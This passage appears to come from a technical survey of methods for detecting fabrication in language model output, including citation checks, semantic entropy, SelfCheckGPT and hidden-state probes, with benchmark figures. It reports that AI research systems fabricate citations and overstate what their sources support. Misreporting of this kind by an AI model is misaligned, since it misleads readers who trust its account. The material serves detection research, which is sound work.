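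When given the source, GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of between 67% and 80% on four sets of summaries, and MiniCheck reached between 70% and 77%. More recent detectors can do much worse on difficult examples. On FaithBench, the test set for summaries, the main HAD model scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing. A simpler version that answers only yes or no scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. Test sets have flaws, but these scores suggest that subtle errors remain hard to detect even when a detector has the source and doesn't need to search for it.

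### Whether a citation exists and what it supports

Checking that a cited case, paper or link exists is the easiest task, because the output contains the search query. Software extracts the title, authors, year and any identifier, looks for a matching record in an index, and compares the details. If there is no matching record, that suggests the reference was invented. If the title matches but the authors or year differ, that suggests the reference was garbled or partly invented. For a link, the software requests the address and checks whether a page comes back. A dead link may once have worked, so it is worth checking an archive before calling the link fabricated.

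A real citation can still fail to support its claim. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware fee dispute, the brief attached invented rules to real cases, so checking that each case existed would have found no problem. In 2023, Perplexity included citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could infer almost nothing about a sentence's accuracy from whether it had a citation.

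A system may not have read what it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna with web search opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A search result shows a title and a few lines, which may be enough to choose a relevant paper but not to learn its limitations.

Their main subject is a less obvious failure, in which the cited documents only partly support a conclusion. In one example, an AI-written report concludes that generating images from discrete tokens looks more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One of its sources is a paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, human raters preferred Emu3 to a version of Stable Diffusion, but Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. A checker that looks for one supporting passage will find the human ratings and approve the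 claim.

To detect overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues extract a report's main conclusions and run two agents over the documents it cites. One agent collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other collects contrary evidence and limitations. Their software groups the findings by topic so that a judge model can compare related findings. The judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, and the researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading.

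Across seven research systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions reached that level in every case. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5, which include pure fabrications, were rare for most systems. These figures depend on a judge model and on the chosen cutoff, so the differences between systems are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. Reading less doesn't fully explain the overstatement, since Luna opened few of its sources and its conclusions were still among the least overstated.

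If research systems now seldom invent sources but often overstate what real sources show, detection research aimed at better citation lookup will miss most of what misleads their readers.

### Where documents fall short

A checker can't tell from a failed search whether the model invented the fact or the search engine missed the right page. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) argues that search errors and missing data limit current methods, and proposes using information already stored in the checking model. This could help with well-documented facts that a search misses, but for obscure facts it brings back the problem of a judge that lacks the answer.

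The checker may also find a source that is wrong. Alansari and Luqman say retrieval-based detection is extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge. Min and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia, where a table shows that a film director won one award for a debut film, but text on the same site mentions various awards and cites a news article that doesn't support this. A checker could reach either verdict depending on which passage it retrieved. Citation lookup has the same problem when fabrications enter scholarly indexes.

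A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. A short biography of Mary I of England in the FActScore paper says that she was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession, but it never explains how she regained her place and became queen. Each claim would score well, but a reader would still be confused. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and ignores omissions. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so an error about a person's hobby lowers it as much as an error about a criminal conviction.

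Recent events are hard to check because reliable sources take time to appear. The *ToE* agent searches social media for recent statements by public figures, which is reasonable if the statement appears on the person's own account but risky if the evidence is strangers repeating a rumour. Private facts, such as an unpublished birthday, may never appear in any source.

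## Detecting fabrication from the model's confidence and consistency

When no source covers a claim, a detector can still look for signs that the model was guessing. It can use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, ask the model how confident it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. None of these methods requires a search, and some work without access to the model's internals.

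### Token probability

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability of each token, which the model has to calculate anyway. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", no occupation should be much more probable than the others, so whichever one the model generates will have a low probability and will probably be wrong.

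A detector turns the probabilities into a score by taking −ln p for each token's probability p, then using either the average or the largest value. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the values are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, so the average is 0.34 and the largest is 0.69. The largest value can expose one doubtful date in an otherwise predictable sentence. Researchers often convert the average into perplexity by raising e to the power of the average, which gives 1.41 here.

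Perplexity is a weak detector on some recent models. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested it on two Qwen3 models with four sets of questions and found an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.62.

One reason is that a model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary models that answer "What is the capital of France?" It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

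| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The second model puts 90% of its probability on Paris, but the detector can detect this only by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. If it counts each wording as a separate answer, both models look equally uncertain.

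Length distorts the score too, because longer answers have lower probabilities. Averaging over tokens corrects for this, although Farquhar and colleagues concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

### Asking the model about its own answer

A detector can prompt the model to add a confidence score to its answer, such as "82%". Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe several refinements. The model may list a few candidate answers with a probability for each, sometimes with "None of the above" as an option. Other detectors convert phrases into numbers, so that "I am not very sure" might count as 0.3. The main weakness is that the stated confidence may reflect a writing style the model learned in training rather than how often it is right.

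One way to test a model's stated confidence is to ask for its confidence in rival answers too. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for its answer and 70% for another that contradicts it. The two can't total more than 100%, so at least one is too high. The DiNCo method divides the first by the total, 0.8/1.5, which lowers the confidence to 53%. It then averages this with a measure of how consistent the model's answers are.

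In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models at Anthropic judge their own answers. In a new prompt, they showed the model the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The detector uses the probability the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can judge answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave its own answers a P(True) above 50%, they were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, P(True) usually stayed near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Models of all sizes were also better at judging answers from smaller models.

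Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them helped significantly with short answers but less with longer ones, such as computer programs. This version already uses consistency, because the prompt shows whether the samples agree.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that training with human feedback, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, made a model's probabilities badly calibrated. Recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The researchers warn that heavier training might cause distortions that this adjustment can't remove.

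### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues, compares a passage with others that the model writes in reply to the same prompt, on the assumption that the passages will agree on facts the model has learned and differ on details it has invented.

The software draws 20 extra passages and scores each sentence of the original against them. In the most accurate version, a judge model checks each extra passage separately for whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "No" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75. A true detail that the other passages omit will therefore also get a high score. Another version needs less computation because it uses a small entailment model, and it counts only contradictions, so omissions matter less.

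The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, that GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had written. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages and found 40% seriously wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score the base rate, which is the share of sentences in the category being detected. The last column covers the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not complete inventions.

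| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Serious errors in partly sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Rarest word among the samples | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a judge model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Judge model with a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because almost three quarters of the sentences were wrong. The last column is more informative. Giving the judge a Wikipedia paragraph instead of the 20 samples barely changed the score on the overall task but added 12 points on the harder one. Checking consistency seems to work about as well as checking a reference text for detecting wholesale invention, but much less well for finding isolated errors.

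The judge model has to compare every sentence with every sample, which took about 38,000 comparisons in this test. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the passage scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The rarest-word method takes even less computation, because it only checks whether a sentence contains a word that the samples seldom use. *SelfCheck-Eval* develops this idea by counting close synonyms together.

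### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, applies the entropy formula to meanings. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together.
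3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about sotorasib ten times. Seven answers give the right target, KRAS G12C; two give KRAS G12D; and one gives a different protein, EGFR.

| Group | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 0.1 | 0.23 |
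| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80. If all ten answers fell into one group, p would be 1 and the entropy would be 0, because ln 1 is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

The score applies to the whole question, so a reader who receives "KRAS G12C" gets the same 0.80 warning as one who receives "EGFR". SelfCheckGPT would treat the two answers differently, since most of the samples support "KRAS G12C" and not "EGFR".

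This calculation counts answers, so it needs only text. The standard version weights each answer by its token probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. Grouping is fairly reliable. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's decisions by hand, it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Grouping also takes fairly little computation, because the software has to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

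For the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and left out the passages that normally accompany some of them, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was:

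| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was a clear improvement in 2024, but with an AUROC of 0.79, a user could catch many of the errors only by accepting many false alarms. Other researchers have since re-tested the method, and their results affect how much such figures can be trusted.

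Some false alarms come from how the software groups answers. Llama 2 correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998, but some of its samples gave the full date and others only "1998". The software groups two answers together only if each entails the other. Because "1998" doesn't entail the full date, it put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

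P(True) may have caught up since then. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that it seemed to improve with model size and expected it to become more competitive. Yao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, fit that expectation. They compared a form of self-evaluation with SINdex, a relative of semantic entropy that groups ten samples by numerical similarity:

| Method (AUROC) | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
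|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Ten-sample consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Self-evaluation scored much higher than consistency on TriviaQA, and the two were close on the other datasets. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, however, self-evaluation scored only 0.58 on SQuAD, compared with 0.74 for consistency.

### Errors that every sample repeats

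When a model repeats the same error in all ten samples, the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a fact the model always gets right. The error therefore goes undetected at any threshold, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

Tan and colleagues, whose results for semantic entropy on stable errors came up earlier, ran the same test on token probability and P(True). These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

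| Method | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing here because the model gives stable errors consistently by definition, while its right answers sometimes vary a little. Right answers are then more likely to be flagged than wrong ones. P(True) does better, probably because it uses the model's judgement of the answer and doesn't depend only on how often the model repeats it.

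The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many stable errors or slightly more.

Suppose a small model makes 300 unstable and 100 stable errors per 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 100 of each. A detector that catches 90% of unstable errors and no stable ones has a recall of 68% on the small model (270 of 400) but only 45% on the larger one (90 of 200). Recall falls because better training has removed many of the errors the detector was good at finding. Tan and colleagues' models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the strongest models of 2026.

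Some methods reword the question before each sample. Wang and Zhang's comparison includes two of these methods, which they ran on the original question and four reworded versions. Rewording might expose errors that the model repeats when the question stays the same but can correct when it is asked differently.

### Questions with several right answers

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may answer "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. The semantic entropy is then 0.69, not far below the 0.80 in the Sotorasib example. If the model were asked to name a desert animal and gave ten different correct answers, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

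Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a related example. If a model asked for a composite number picks a random whole number from 1 to 100 each time, about three quarters of its answers will be right, but they will rarely agree.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer. The study tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. Its main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how well a score picks out the answers to discard. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

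| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Questions with several right answers hurt stated confidence more than the other methods, though the effect varied by model, and stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached 0.86, about twice the figure for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore work much better with a strong model than older tests on small models suggest.

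Vague questions cause missed errors instead of false alarms. When a user asks which club first won "those tournaments" without naming them, models usually settle on one interpretation and answer consistently. The answers look certain, even though the models should have asked which tournaments the user meant. The study counts any definite reply to a vague question as an error, even if it happens to match what the user meant.

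A detector would be more useful if it could identify why the samples disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to classify the cause as an unclear question or a lack of knowledge in the first model. Clarifying the questions labelled unclear greatly reduced the disagreement, but clarifying those labelled as missing knowledge had little effect. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a measure of ambiguity helps predict errors, but its models must be trained on questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

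### Cost, long answers and reasoning

Sampling ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating the original. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict the entropy from hidden states, which avoids sampling at the time of use.

Long answers are harder to check because two samples may cover different facts without disagreeing. To check biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the detector averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this beat both P(True) and simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, except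 that P(True) did slightly better once the detector rejected more than about 20% of the claims. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since a biography of 30 claims needs 180 extra answers with two questions per claim.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the extra questions. It samples the whole answer 25 times and checks whether each sample supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. If 15 samples support it, five contradict it and five do neither, the entropy over these three outcomes is 0.95. But a claim that all 25 samples contradict has an entropy of 0, the same as a claim that all 25 support. SelfCheckGPT would give the contradicted claim the highest possible score, which seems much more sensible.

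Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so comparing only their final answers ignores most of what they wrote. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that a detector may appear to assess the reasoning when it mainly measures whether the final answers agree. Two chains of reasoning can reach the same answer even if one of them contains an invented step.

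The reasoning may be a better signal. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that reason about images. The entropy of the reasoning tokens predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning did almost as well, at 0.776. The entropy of the final answer did worse than chance. This is probably because the reasoning already determines the answer, so the final tokens have a high probability whether or not the answer is true. It isn't clear that the same figures would hold for questions without images, but *SELFDOUBT* (2026) also uses the reasoning, with a score that compares signs of hedging with signs of checking.

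### What outsiders can measure

Users of a closed model can always measure its stated confidence and the agreement between its samples, which are the two text-only signals in the detector benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026). Access to token probabilities depends on the developer and can change. OpenAI began providing them for GPT-4 only after Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, and *Why Don't You Know?* reports that they are unavailable for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

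| Signal | What the detector needs | Extra answers to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | None, or one short reply |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or a written verdict as a cruder substitute | One short reply |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 in the original test |
| Semantic entropy | Text, if it counts answers | Usually ten |

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) shows how to use token probabilities to assess a single answer without sampling more. If the developer doesn't provide these probabilities, a user can run the answer through a separate open model and read that model's probabilities instead. Pesaranghader and Li caution that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text. This substitute worked badly in the SelfCheckGPT test, where the average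 token probability from LLaMA 30B scored 75.4, barely above guessing at 73.0, while GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83.2.

Wang and Zhang provide the broadest comparison of text-only methods, having tested 24 on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen3 models. No method was best under all conditions, but those that combined several signals did well under most.

Combining signals doesn't necessarily prevent stable errors from being missed. BSDetector, one of the combined methods, computes its confidence in an answer as 0.7 times the consistency of the samples plus 0.3 times the model's own verdict. The verdict is scored 1 for "Correct", 0.5 for "Not sure" and 0 for "Incorrect". If every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the confidence is at least 0.7, even when the model rates the answer "Incorrect".

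## Detecting fabrication from the model's internal states

A detector can also read the hidden states that a model computes before its token probabilities. Such a detector doesn't depend on the model's samples disagreeing, so it might catch errors that the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues' probe had some success detecting these errors on science questions.

### How to build a probe

A typical probe takes five steps:

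1. Collect answers. Put several thousand questions to the model and keep what it writes.
2. Label each answer as sound or fabricated, usually by comparing it with a known answer.
3. Store hidden states. Choose one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer, and save the numbers the model computes there. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 4,000 numbers per answer.
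4. Fit a classifier. The software looks for weights that give fabricated answers high scores and sound answers low ones.
5. Read off a score for each new answer.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

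Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.3, −1) with b = −0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the probe's estimate of the chance of fabrication is about 65%.

The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. If we picture each hidden state as a point in space, the weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far along that direction the point lies. It can't learn a rule such as "fabricated if exactly one of these two numbers is high". Researchers often want this restriction because a more complicated classifier might compute the answer itself, and its success would then be weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain.

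Labelling the training answers is usually the most laborious part of building a probe. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) labelled answers without human annotators by combining text matching, a measure of similarity in meaning and the verdicts of a judge model. Running a probe takes very little time. Theirs took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while Llama 2 7B took more than 4 seconds to write one.

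### True and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained SAPLMA, the best-known early detector of this kind, on 6,084 true and false statements, most of which came from tables. For example, the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes false when the 1 is replaced with a number from another row, such as 34.

Azaria and Mitchell had reason to expect a model's internal states to indicate whether a sentence is false, because a model needs this information to predict text well. For example, a sentence claiming that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to be followed by one calling this an old misconception. They also explain why a model might write a falsehood that it could detect afterwards. It generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so it may begin a sentence that is hard to finish correctly,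 such as "Pluto is the smallest". In March 2023, GPT-4 incorrectly continued this with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and companies. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. For OPT, the best layer was the 20th of 32, and accuracy there ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave only 54%.

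Testing a classifier on a new topic doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. The classifier may have learned something closer to "true and contains no negation" than to "true".

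### Measuring agreement inside the model

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden states to improve on methods that compare sampled answers. It samples ten answers to a question, takes the hidden state from a middle layer at each answer's last token, and measures how much the ten states differ. This measurement replaces the step in semantic entropy that groups answers by meaning, and it needs no labels or trained classifier.

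The measure, EigenScore, starts from a table of how strongly each pair of hidden states varies together, called a covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_K for K answers, show how much variation there is in each independent direction. The score is the average of their logarithms:

E = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

With two answers whose states each have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, where c is the correlation between the states. If the answers mean nearly the same thing and c is 0.99, the score is (ln 1.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or about −1.96. If the states are unrelated and c is 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score rises to 0. A higher score therefore means more disagreement. (In practice the method adds a small constant, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.)

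For LLaMA 7B, an early open model, the AUROC on four sets of questions was:

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Shared wording between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore helped most on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are longer. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore and needed no extra samples.

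Like semantic entropy, EigenScore can miss an error that all ten samples repeat, because their hidden states are similar. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by cutting off extreme values in the hidden states, which they suspected made the model overconfident. This added about one point on CoQA and half a point on Natural Questions, too little to suggest that it exposes many repeated errors. *D-Score* (2026) also avoids sampling by computing a score from the shape of the hidden states in a single pass.

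### Predicting disagreement without sampling

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden state whether its sampled answers to the same question would disagree in meaning. For each training question, the software stores a hidden state from one answer, samples ten more answers and computes their semantic entropy. It labels the question "high" or "low" and fits a logistic regression to those labels, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, which lets it give a warning before the model starts writing.

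The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. In one check, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when both were tested on familiar kinds of questions. On unfamiliar kinds, these probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher. One likely explanation is that a probe trained on correctness learns which subjects the model is bad at, and this doesn't carry over to other questions. Sampling ten answers still detected more errors than these probes did. Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss stable errors, as semantic entropy itself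 does.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

All these detectors give one score to a short answer or a sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores every token in a long answer as the model produces it. The probe targets invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because software can mark exactly which tokens belong to them.

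To get labels, the researchers asked open models for detailed answers about biographies, court cases, scientific topics and references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. When it couldn't find enough information, the researchers counted the entity as fabricated. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

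An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, the last digits may be the only error, and averaging over the whole phrase would lower the score.

They tested a plain linear probe and a "LoRA probe", which also trains small additions to the model's own layers. A LoRA probe can change what the model writes, so training includes a penalty to limit this. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a 10% false alarm rate in brackets:

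| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes were trained on long factual answers and trivia, but not on medical questions or mathematics. They outperform semantic entropy most on long answers, where readers also most need to know which part is wrong.

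Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama when a token's score passed a threshold and replace the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, Llama normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the right answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical.

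A sentence can be false without containing an invented name. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" is false, although the person, the prize and the year are all real. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases to handle such cases, but the method mainly targets entities.

### A shift of the average

Many researchers have tried to improve probes by making them more complicated. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether the complexity helps. They took pairs of right and wrong answers from three existing datasets, had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read them, and compared the hidden states.

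The mean shift is the average hidden state for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. If the averages were (3, 4) and (1, 4), the shift would be (2, 0), and a detector could ignore the second number. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift adjusted for how the numbers vary together | 0.920 |
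| Logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Any position except along the mean shift | 0.499 |

A single direction therefore gives most of the signal. The adjustment helps because some of the 4,000 or so numbers are noisy or nearly duplicate each other, and a good probe gives those less weight. The penalty also helps, by keeping the probe from fitting noise in its training examples. Lee and colleagues tried 12 more complicated designs, and none did better than logistic regression with the penalty. Combining five layers raised the average only from 0.952 to 0.954.

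The last row of the table is weaker evidence for simplicity than it appears. Once the two groups have the same average, every weighted sum of their numbers also has the same average in both, so a linear probe has almost nothing left to use. A small neural network provides better evidence because it could have found a curved boundary, yet it came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine cases.

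Simple probes may be enough only when models read answers that somebody else supplied, as in this kind of test. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained probes on answers that Llama 2 7B had written itself, and their larger, more complicated probes did best. Lee and colleagues also computed a mean shift from supplied answers and tested it on 817 answers that a Qwen model had written. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that separated right from wrong in the supplied answers was almost perpendicular to the one that separated them in the model's own answers.

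### Falsehood or missing knowledge

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper implies that a model's internal state indicates when a statement is false. Cheang and colleagues argue that it mainly reflects whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. That would explain why their probes detected guesses much more reliably than errors based on misleading associations.

One study traced how a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers build up information about Obama at the tokens of his name. Middle layers pass it to the last token of the prompt through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The upper layers then turn it into the name of a city. This same process produces both the right answer, "Honolulu", and the wrong one, "Chicago". When the model has learned little about a person, much less information reaches the last token, but the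 model still produces a plausible city.

In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, the hidden states at the last token have an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25, similarity has fallen to about 0.2 both among right answers and among errors based on associations, because information about each person has pushed the states apart. It is still about 0.5 among guesses. A probe can find the cluster of guesses, but the states for right answers and errors based on associations are mixed together.

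Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as an association if blocking attention from the person's name changed the prediction more than it did for the average right answer. This selects errors that resemble right answers in at least one respect. The researchers acknowledge this for the measurements of attention, but other measurements, such as the strength of the signal at the name, show the same pattern.

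The conclusion is also a little too strong. On Llama's association errors, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.49 for token probability. The probe could therefore use the hidden states to distinguish some false associations from facts, though not well enough to rely on.

Lee and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their probes reached 0.94 on TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths. Pushing a Qwen model's hidden states along the mean shift also made its answers to those questions less truthful, and pushing them the other way made them more truthful. But the wrong answers in the probe test came from the dataset, and the model would probably never have given many of them. Cheang and colleagues tested errors the model itself had produced, which are the kind a detector has to catch in use.

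In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, training probes on guesses and false associations together also lowered the AUROC on guesses from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They recommend reporting results for each kind of error separately, because a good overall score can hide a failure on questions about famous subjects. They tested only short completions by two small models. Obeso and colleagues tested long answers and larger models but didn't separate the two kinds of error, so it is unclear how many false associations their probes catch.

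### Whether probes work on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues raise a more general doubt. They examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked everything that the supplied documents don't support. The collection covers three tasks, and Llama 2 7B fabricated something in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising articles.

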